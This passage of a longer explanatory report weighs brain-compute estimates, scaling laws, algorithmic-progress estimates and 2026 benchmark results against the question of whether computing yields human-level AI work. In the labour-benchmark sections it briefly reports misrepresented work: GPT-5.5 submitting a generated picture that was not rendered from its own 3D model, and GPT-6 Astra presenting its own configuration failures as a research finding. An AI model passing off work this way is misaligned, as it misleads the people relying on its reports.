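*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used a more careful version for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimated how many automated researchers a leading AI company could run in early 2027.

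1. The company has 7 million H100-equivalents and assigns 6% of them, about 400,000, to running AI researchers.
2. It uses 4,000 specialised chips, each with 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, 200 times the bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory.
3. The model has 10 trillion parameters of 4 bits each, which fill 5 terabytes. Another 11 terabytes hold the contexts of 440 copies, at 20,000 tokens each.
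4. For every token, the chip reads all 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes per second, each copy writes 45 tokens a second.

The company can run fewer copies to make each one faster. By Dean's figures, 1,000 of these chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts total output about fifteenfold. He settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second for the company's 4,000 chips, and calls this about 20 times human thinking speed. For late 2027, his detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second, while his summary gives a million copies at 50 times human speed. These are equivalent to 22 million and 50 million workers thinking at human speed, respectively.

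Some of the inputs look optimistic. If the model stores a key and a value for every dimension he lists, one context would fill 250 gigabytes and a chip would hold 44 copies. His figure of 440 therefore requires compressing the stored context tenfold, which is about what existing models achieve. Arithmetic may also be a tighter limit than he allows. At two FLOP per parameter, running 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second would take 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 1.7 times the 8-bit peak of 400,000 H100s. The chips would have to run 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit speed and sustain 87% of that higher peak.

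Dean's numbers imply about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of 8-bit peak speed per human-speed worker, which falls inside Carlsmith's range. This agreement is not evidence for either figure, because Dean derives his from an assumed model size and an assumed human thinking speed of about 11 tokens a second. He takes each copy's ability from the *AI 2027* scenario, so his calculation would give the same number of copies even if the model could not do research at all.

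### Pricing labour in computing

The economist Pascual Restrepo uses this kind of equivalence to value work. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do every economically valuable task, given enough computing. An employer there has no reason to pay a person more than a computer would cost for the same work. As computing expands, wages therefore approach the value of the computing that would replace the worker. That value depends on what else the computing could produce, so wages need not be low, but labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

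Restrepo assumes the software exists. The exchange rate between computing and human work then determines the wage, and estimates of the brain's computing speed vary so widely that the wage could be almost anything. The table applies his reasoning to an H100 that costs $34,000 and runs at its 8-bit peak for four years, leaving out the cost of electricity and servers. The last column divides the combined speed of the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 by the speed needed to match one person.

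| FLOP/s needed per person | Cost per hour | People the world's AI chips would match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | half a cent | 3 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | $0.49 | 30 million |
| 10¹⁷ | $49 | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | $490 | 30,000 |
| 10²¹ | $490,000 | 30 |

### Does enough speed bring the software?

People who read these numbers as forecasts of ability expect the software to follow the hardware. They reason that the brain is a physical system that does all the tasks in question, so some finite amount of computation is enough. Once researchers can afford that amount, they can try many designs at full scale, and companies have a strong motive to keep trying because human labour is valuable. In an exchange that Carlsmith quotes, Moravec called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

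Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, attacked this way of forecasting in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little help in estimating the amount the other needs. The brain also runs on 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive in the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought that the better researchers understand the problem, the less computing they need, so they might need far less or far more than the brain uses. He expected human-level AI to come from methods not yet known, whose computing needs nobody could estimate from the brain.

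The nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of his point. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, and Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report models that reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but no simulated worm yet behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers lack the data to build one, because the best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. Moravec's defenders can fairly answer that copying a particular animal is harder than building an equally capable program, and that few companies would pay for a simulated worm.

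Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied to Yudkowsky later that month. He used Cotra's model mainly to bound the date of human-level AI. If researchers find a method that needs less computation than the one she modelled, human-level AI arrives sooner, so unknown methods are a reason to doubt late dates more than early ones.

Cotra answers mostly through the design of her model, which estimates when someone could afford to train a mind, whereas Moravec estimated when a computer could run one. Carlsmith explains that this matters because training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand. The cost of training therefore includes part of the difficulty of finding the program, which a comparison with the brain's 20 watts leaves out. Cotra's 2020 draft also acknowledged that its date could be wrong in either direction, since a cheaper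 method could bring it forward and a shortage of data or engineering could delay it.

These replies work only if training a large enough network with known methods would produce human-level abilities. Otherwise, the date when such training becomes affordable puts no bound on when human-level AI will arrive. Neuroscience can't show that the training would work, and Carlsmith calls the question of which training produces which abilities "knotty". Yudkowsky is therefore right that a brain estimate alone gives no date. His objection is weaker against a forecast that adds evidence about how abilities grow with training.

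### Chips that already reach 10¹⁵

Single chips have offered about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s since the H100 came out in 2022. Dean lists the H100 as the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, followed by the B200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it did not produce human-level output when it shipped in 2022. This is evidence against the view that machines will match people as soon as they reach that speed. It is consistent with Carlsmith's claim that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough with the right software. That software could still be missing, or the real requirement could be higher than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the evidence since 2022 doesn't show which explanation is correct.

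The H100 also falls far short of the brain in memory capacity and bandwidth. At 4.7 bits per synapse, one of the estimates Carlsmith cites, the brain's synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 730 to 7,300 H100s. Fetching one synapse's value for each arriving spike would require 6 to 590 terabytes per second, while an H100 can fetch 3.35. A program that works differently from the brain might need much less memory, but then the brain's operation count is no guide to how much computing the program needs either.

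Training also takes computation. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train it, a billion times as much. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Dean estimates that OpenAI was already using about 300 times as many as the brain, 3 × 10²⁶, for a single training run in 2024.

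## How much better do results get with more computing?

A chip can reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without doing a person's work, but extra speed might still improve results in a regular way. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for such a pattern in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they collected records of performance and of the computing power behind it, then fitted a straight line:

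performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b is the gain from ten times as much computing, and the gains per doubling below are 0.301 times b. The chess data run from a 1957 program to the 2019 computer championship, and most of the Go data come from games against people. NOAA, the American weather agency, supplied the errors in its temperature forecasts since the 1970s. The protein data come from a contest in which teams predict the shapes of molecules and are scored from 0 to 100. The oil data cover BP's exploratory offshore wells.

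| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 73 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 74 | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature, 3 days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 2.0 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil wells (BP) | 43 percentage points | 13 | 85% | 33 |

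Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing accounts for half or more of the improvement in these fields. In each one, performance rose steadily only because computing power grew exponentially. A chess program gains 242 points from each tenfold increase in computing, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 100,000 units to a million.

In chess, this pattern arises because a program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each player has 10 options per turn, each extra turn of foresight multiplies the work by ten, so looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Weather models have a similar problem, because halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

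### A doubling in chess

Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent expects to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 73 points gives 0.60, so a program on a machine twice as fast should take about 60% of the points from its slower copy. A tenfold advantage in speed gives about 80%. In 2021 the program Stockfish had a rating of 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human has reached. At 73 points per doubling, a gain of that size takes about nine doublings, or 560 times as much computing.

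A hardware forecast looks less dramatic when converted into results. Cotra's curve levels off at a millionfold gain in operations per dollar, which is six tenfold steps. At a constant budget, that gain would add about 1,450 rating points in chess, or take 2°F off the error of a three-day temperature forecast.

The trend lines cannot continue forever. NOAA's three-day error was 3.0°F in 2017, so nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring it to zero, which is impossible with imperfect measurements of a chaotic atmosphere. The BP result is the least convincing. On the fitted trend, the success rate at constant computing falls by 14 percentage points a year as the easier wells run out, and no success rate can fall that fast for a decade. The protein result rests on five data points, because almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computing they used.

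"Variation explained" is also not a reliable measure of how much computing contributed, because computing power and programming skill both rose over the decades, and a line fitted to one picks up some of the effect of the other. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figure for computing includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They base their case for causation on experiments within each field. NOAA, for instance, tests a larger model by letting it run past its normal deadline, then uses the results to justify buying a faster computer.

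### Old programs on new machines

A more direct way to separate the effects of hardware and software is to run new software on old hardware. In 1997 IBM beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish would play at Kasparov's level on a 486 home computer from 1994. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 is rated 3,400 on recent hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer.

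*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the opposite test, using Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good home computer became about eight times faster between those years, which is three doublings. The old program needed 32 times as much computing to match the new one, so the improvement in software was equivalent to five doublings.

With eight times the computing, Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points, or 63 per doubling. That is 50% of the gap between the versions on an independent rating list, or 30% of the gap when versions of Stockfish play only each other, a method that exaggerates differences. Software accounts for the remaining 50 to 70%. These games were very fast, and the split may differ in slow ones. An attempt to extend the comparison to older programs failed because Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to modern Stockfish,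 so its rating could not be measured.

The 63 points per doubling are close to Thompson and colleagues' 73, so their figure seems to be mostly a real effect of speed. The split of credit between hardware and software is less stable, since it depends on how quickly programmers improved the software in the period chosen. Software has also mattered outside chess. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old programs for solving logic puzzles on new computers, and modern programs on 20-year-old computers. They found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

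These tests show that the computing speed needed to equal a chess champion depends on the program. Rebel 6 is rated 2,415 on a Pentium 90, a chip from the same period as the 486. On similar hardware, Stockfish playing at Kasparov's level would be roughly 400 points stronger. The required number of operations per second therefore fell by a factor of a hundred or more, while the game and the champion stayed the same.

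### The scaling law for training

For language models, the best-known relationship between computing and results comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

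Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP and brings its loss to 0.25 above the floor. Ten times as much computing, used to increase the model size and the amount of text by the same factor, cuts that gap to 0.17, and another tenfold increase cuts it to 0.12. Each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap.

A lower loss does not necessarily mean that a model does better work. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates training computing to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (it adds 0.79 to their natural logarithm). A model that scores 50% would rise to 69%, then 83%, then 91% with successive tenfold increases. The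 gains shrink as scores approach the 100% limit, so a flat score may only mean that the test has become too easy.

The best model at the end of that period used about 5,000 times as much training computing as the best at the start. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing. Away from the frontier, computing predicts performance much less well. Even among models from the same developer, and after allowing for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computing 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

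### How fast does the software improve?

Researchers usually measure software progress as the yearly fall in the computing needed for training to reach a given result. A sixfold efficiency gain means this year's methods need a sixth as much computing as last year's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares the effect to owning a larger fleet of chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the requirement halved every eight to nine months between 2012 and 2023, or fell nearly threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, C, and related it to training computing F:

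C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, since models within a family differ in size but share a training method. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

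By the same formula, the 1.05-point difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would have taken about 500 times as much computing without better methods. But k is very uncertain. The Llama 3.1 family gives a k of 0.12, which implies a 20-fold gain a year from better software, while Llama 2 gives 0.20, which implies a fourfold gain. A lower k means that computing helps less, so better software must explain more of the observed progress. Across the families, the plausible gain ranges from none to 50-fold.

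*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoids this formula. It tracks the least training computing that any model has used so far to reach a fixed score. From 2023 to 2025, that minimum fell by a weighted average of 57-fold a year, with a median of 16-fold. Results for individual scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold, which shows how much a few unusual models can change the estimated trend.

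| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | initial training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64, with later data |
| Ho and colleagues | leading models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2 to 200 around an overall guess of 20 |
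| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | all training, author's guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

The MIRI estimate is higher partly because it measures how little computing developers need to repeat an earlier result. By then they know the result is possible, and they can train a small model on a large one's answers without counting the large one's computing. They may also have prepared their models for the kinds of questions in the test.

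Higher running costs can offset some of the savings in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its larger predecessor, Qwen2.5-72B, with about a tenth of the training computing, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote many more tokens per answer.

Epoch AI also advises caution because much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is probably better training data, and some of the rest may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether it depends on scale by training small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. The inventions they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

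Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design that replaced an older type of network called the LSTM after 2017. Epoch AI notes that in the experiments, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to the size of 2023 models, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text together explain 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence for the exact share.

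If Gundlach and colleagues are right, forecasters can't simply multiply hardware progress by software progress, because the two aren't independent. Some inventions pay off only in large training runs, so software progress would slow if hardware growth did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) counters that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do.

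### More computing for each answer

A trained model can also use more computing on each question. In the chess and weather results, the extra operations already go into each question, by searching further or modelling the air in finer detail. Language models use more computing by writing a longer chain of reasoning before they answer, or by making several attempts.

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made longer reasoning standard. In OpenAI's charts, each tenfold increase in computing per answer raised accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, by roughly the same number of percentage points. With a single attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised this to 83%. Using a scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts, which took a thousand times as much computing as a single attempt, raised it to 93%. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning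 models gained about as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times more training computing.

In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues at Stanford tested repeated attempts at fixing real software faults. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of the faults with a single attempt at each, and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. Automated tests could check each repair, so the extra attempts had practical value.

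On mathematics problems with no automatic check, however, a hundred times more computing did not make the final answers more accurate. The share of problems that a small Llama model solved at least once rose from about 83% with 100 attempts to 98% with 10,000. But when the researchers used voting or a scoring model to choose the final answer, accuracy stayed at about 41%.

Extra attempts keep improving results longest when answers are easy to check reliably, as with a formal proof or a program that must pass good tests. The gains level off early when the judge makes mistakes, or when judging an answer takes nearly as much skill as producing it. Legal opinions and business plans are closer to the tasks where gains level off early.

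Extra training can reduce the number of attempts a model needs. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after extra training in reasoning. The models with extra training were right more often on one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems at least once. The training seems to have made correct answers more likely without greatly expanding the range of problems the models could solve.

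### Many fast attempts or one better one

Suppose a fast model solves a task on 5% of attempts, and a slower, better model solves it on 60%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n fast attempts is right is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^n

The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%, slightly above the better model's 60%. If checking is free and always correct, the 20 fast attempts give better results. They may also be cheap, since one chip can run them at the same time.

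Suppose a person has to check the answers, at ten minutes each, and stops at the first right one. On average they read 12.8 answers, which takes 128 minutes, and 36% of the time they find no right answer. If they could do the task alone in two hours, the fast model saves them no time, whereas checking the better model's single answer takes ten minutes.

An automatic checker removes that problem but makes its own errors. Say it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. For each fast attempt, the chance of an accepted right answer is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the chance of an accepted wrong one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The answer the user takes is therefore right only about 32% of the time (0.045 ÷ 0.14).

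| Model and checker | Success with 20 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model, perfect checker | 64% | 100% |
| Fast model, imperfect checker | 31% | 32% |
| Better model, imperfect checker | 93% | 93% |

No number of fast attempts gets past 32% with this checker. A faster chip would only reach that limit sooner, whereas a better model or checker would raise it.

The assumption that attempts are independent is also optimistic. A success rate of 5% might mean that the model has a small chance on every task, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. In the second case, repeated attempts add nothing, even with a perfect checker.

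The same problem arises when forecasters convert computing into a number of workers. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that standard economic models of research assume that enough weak researchers can match one strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Parallel workers also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress.

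Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks, of which AI can do a share α, and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited computing, total output cannot exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people would produce alone. The parameter σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, unlimited computing raises output at most about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. Both figures depend heavily on σ, which economists have not measured well for research, but for any value between 0 and 1 output has a ceiling that only an AI able to do more of the tasks can raise.

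## Do AI systems with ample computing produce human-level work?

In one 2026 trial, AI agents could spend up to 24 hours and $150 of computing on a single job. Budgets this large let researchers test whether ample computing produces human-level output, meaning work that a competent judge would accept in place of a skilled person's. By that standard, the best systems of late 2026 beat most people at several kinds of hard problem but still fail on most commissioned work. They are improving so quickly that scores can be out of date within months.

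### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing whether a paying customer would accept an AI agent's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, introduced this test of 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and a paid professional's finished work. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

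The table gives the share of projects each agent passed. The first five scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the last three in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, from comparisons published by Anthropic, which makes the Opus and Fable models. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Share accepted | Projects out of 240 |
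|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The best score has doubled about four times in 13 months. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that it had barely moved from 2.5%, but that was soon out of date. The score can't keep doubling for long, since one more doubling would take it to 83%. Hinchcliffe also warns that a score of 41.3% on these projects doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of jobs, because the sample is restricted and a job involves more than a series of separate projects.

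Better models explain only part of the rise. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, which they could operate by clicking and typing. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center reports that this loop improved results, but not how much of the improvement came from the loop and how much from the newer models.

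The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge on older AI models until its average acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%. On two newer AI models, the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8% of projects, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows what such a judge can miss. The project required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to produce a convincing picture that was not rendered from that model. A judge has to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, which is the kind of work that agents do badly.

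### Tasks from the office

Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published in February, the researcher Anson Ho gave them three tasks:

- Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code produced a working page, but its predictions differed widely from the real model's.
- Write an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again.
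- Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

Ho gave each task a 5 or 10% chance of success by the end of 2026. He put the chance at 50% by late 2027 for the website, mid-2028 for publishing and about the end of 2028 for writing.

Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular test in five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results against the standards they apply to human employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. If an employee had submitted the work, every piece would still have needed revision or rejection.

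Some of the mistakes were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to imitate but put so much information into its own that readers would have struggled to understand it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others. As of 17 November, none had reached the level that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks.

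Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes this result look a little worse for AI than it is. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that AI has learned, models may never pass the remaining ones, even as AI takes over more of the job.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers a wider range of professions. More than 250 industry experts helped build its more than 1,000 long tasks, which span 55 fields and have verifiable outcomes. According to the paper's abstract, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average.

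This is probably the Berkeley test that several news outlets described in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* gives an overall pass rate of 26.2% and an average of 2.6% on the hardest tier. On that tier, OpenAI's Codex reached 8.6% and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 failed every task. The College Fix attributes the 2.6% figure to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. That average differs from the one in the abstract, perhaps because the test keeps growing.

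Later scores on *Agents' Last Exam* give partial credit, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent finished. OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 ahead of Fable 5.2 on these scores, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The comparison with Fable is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

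AA-Briefcase is a business test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the reported share of tasks fully solved was 3%. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives later ratings of 1,562 points for GPT-6 Astra and 1,662 for Fable 5.1. These ratings rank the two models but do not show whether either one fully solves more than 3% of the tasks.

An employer also needs to know how often a system gets the same job right. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts in AA-AnalystAgent, a test on real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, that score would require 91% accuracy on each attempt. An analyst who gets one answer in eleven wrong would still need someone to check the work.

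### Tasks where machines match or beat people

AI systems do far better on some problems that very few people can solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the set in July 2025. Epoch AI later corrected many of the problems and kept 43. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 42 of the 43, or 98%. Astra then solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

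ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn new skills by putting it in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all the environments, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

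Astra scored 99.9% on this test with OpenAI's own method of managing the model's context, the information it has available while it works. In a second result from the same day, it scored only 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which treats every developer's model alike. The 99.9% is a reasonable measure of what the whole product can do, because customers can use the model with OpenAI's software, but the 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence, because the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

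Agents can also use large amounts of computing productively when a program checks each step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it wrote the proof in a language that a computer can verify line by line. By Hinchcliffe's account, about 1,000 agents worked on this at once. That comes to 30,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as one person working full time would put in over 15 years. Mathematicians had known the proof since the 1990s, though, so the agents did not have to find it.

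AI systems have done well at persuasion, even though it has no automatic checker. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are a strict test of human-level output because people gave their own money. AI's strengths therefore extend beyond mathematics and code to some work that involves dealing with people.

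GDPval, an OpenAI test, may help explain why results for office work vary so much. Hundreds of experts helped build its tasks from real jobs across the American economy. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, as Ho noted in February, and Opus 4.6 probably did better. Ho reported in the same article that agents based on models of that generation failed all three of his own tasks. His explanation is that a benchmark has to be quick and repeatable, so its designers choose tidy tasks that come with everything needed to complete them. Employees often have to find the relevant information themselves, and much of it is in other people's heads or in an unwritten house style.

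### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tries to put many kinds of task on one scale. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR obtains a human time for each task, runs the model on all of them and fits a curve. One way to write such a curve is

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^b

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b controls how quickly success falls on longer tasks. When t equals h, the right side is 1, so p is 50%.

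A horizon of 40 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. People often misread it to mean that the model works for 40 hours or can replace an employee for a week. If b is 0.87, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 8 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take about 12 minutes.

The horizon has grown quickly. METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about a work week, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. That rate multiplies the horizon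 by ten each year, which agrees well with the growth since GPT-5 if a work week is 40 hours.

The latest time horizons are less certain than the early ones. METR warned in May that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would need for these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An error in those estimates would cause an error in the horizon.

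METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, the models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Abilities grow fastest on problems with checkable answers, as one would expect, because developers train models heavily on them. It is much less clear how far those gains carry over to choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

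The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. That is reasonable for software, but the Center for AI Safety found that it doesn't hold on the Remote Labor Index, where an agent's success rate stays flat or rises slightly as tasks take people longer. Agents can finish some artwork and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe a piece of music or test a video game in real time. No single horizon describes what a model can do across such varied work. Even among computer tasks, Ho pointed out that METR's horizons for those that involve looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than its headline figures. At those ratios, a 40-hour horizon would be 24 minutes to an hour.

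Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's chart, and that the gap is growing, though he credits METR with trying to close it. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam's evidence is stronger for coming from work that people needed done. But staff probably give an agent harder work as it improves, which would hold down its measured success rate. The internal data are therefore good evidence that METR's figures overstate what agents do in practice today, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving.

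### From more output to more products

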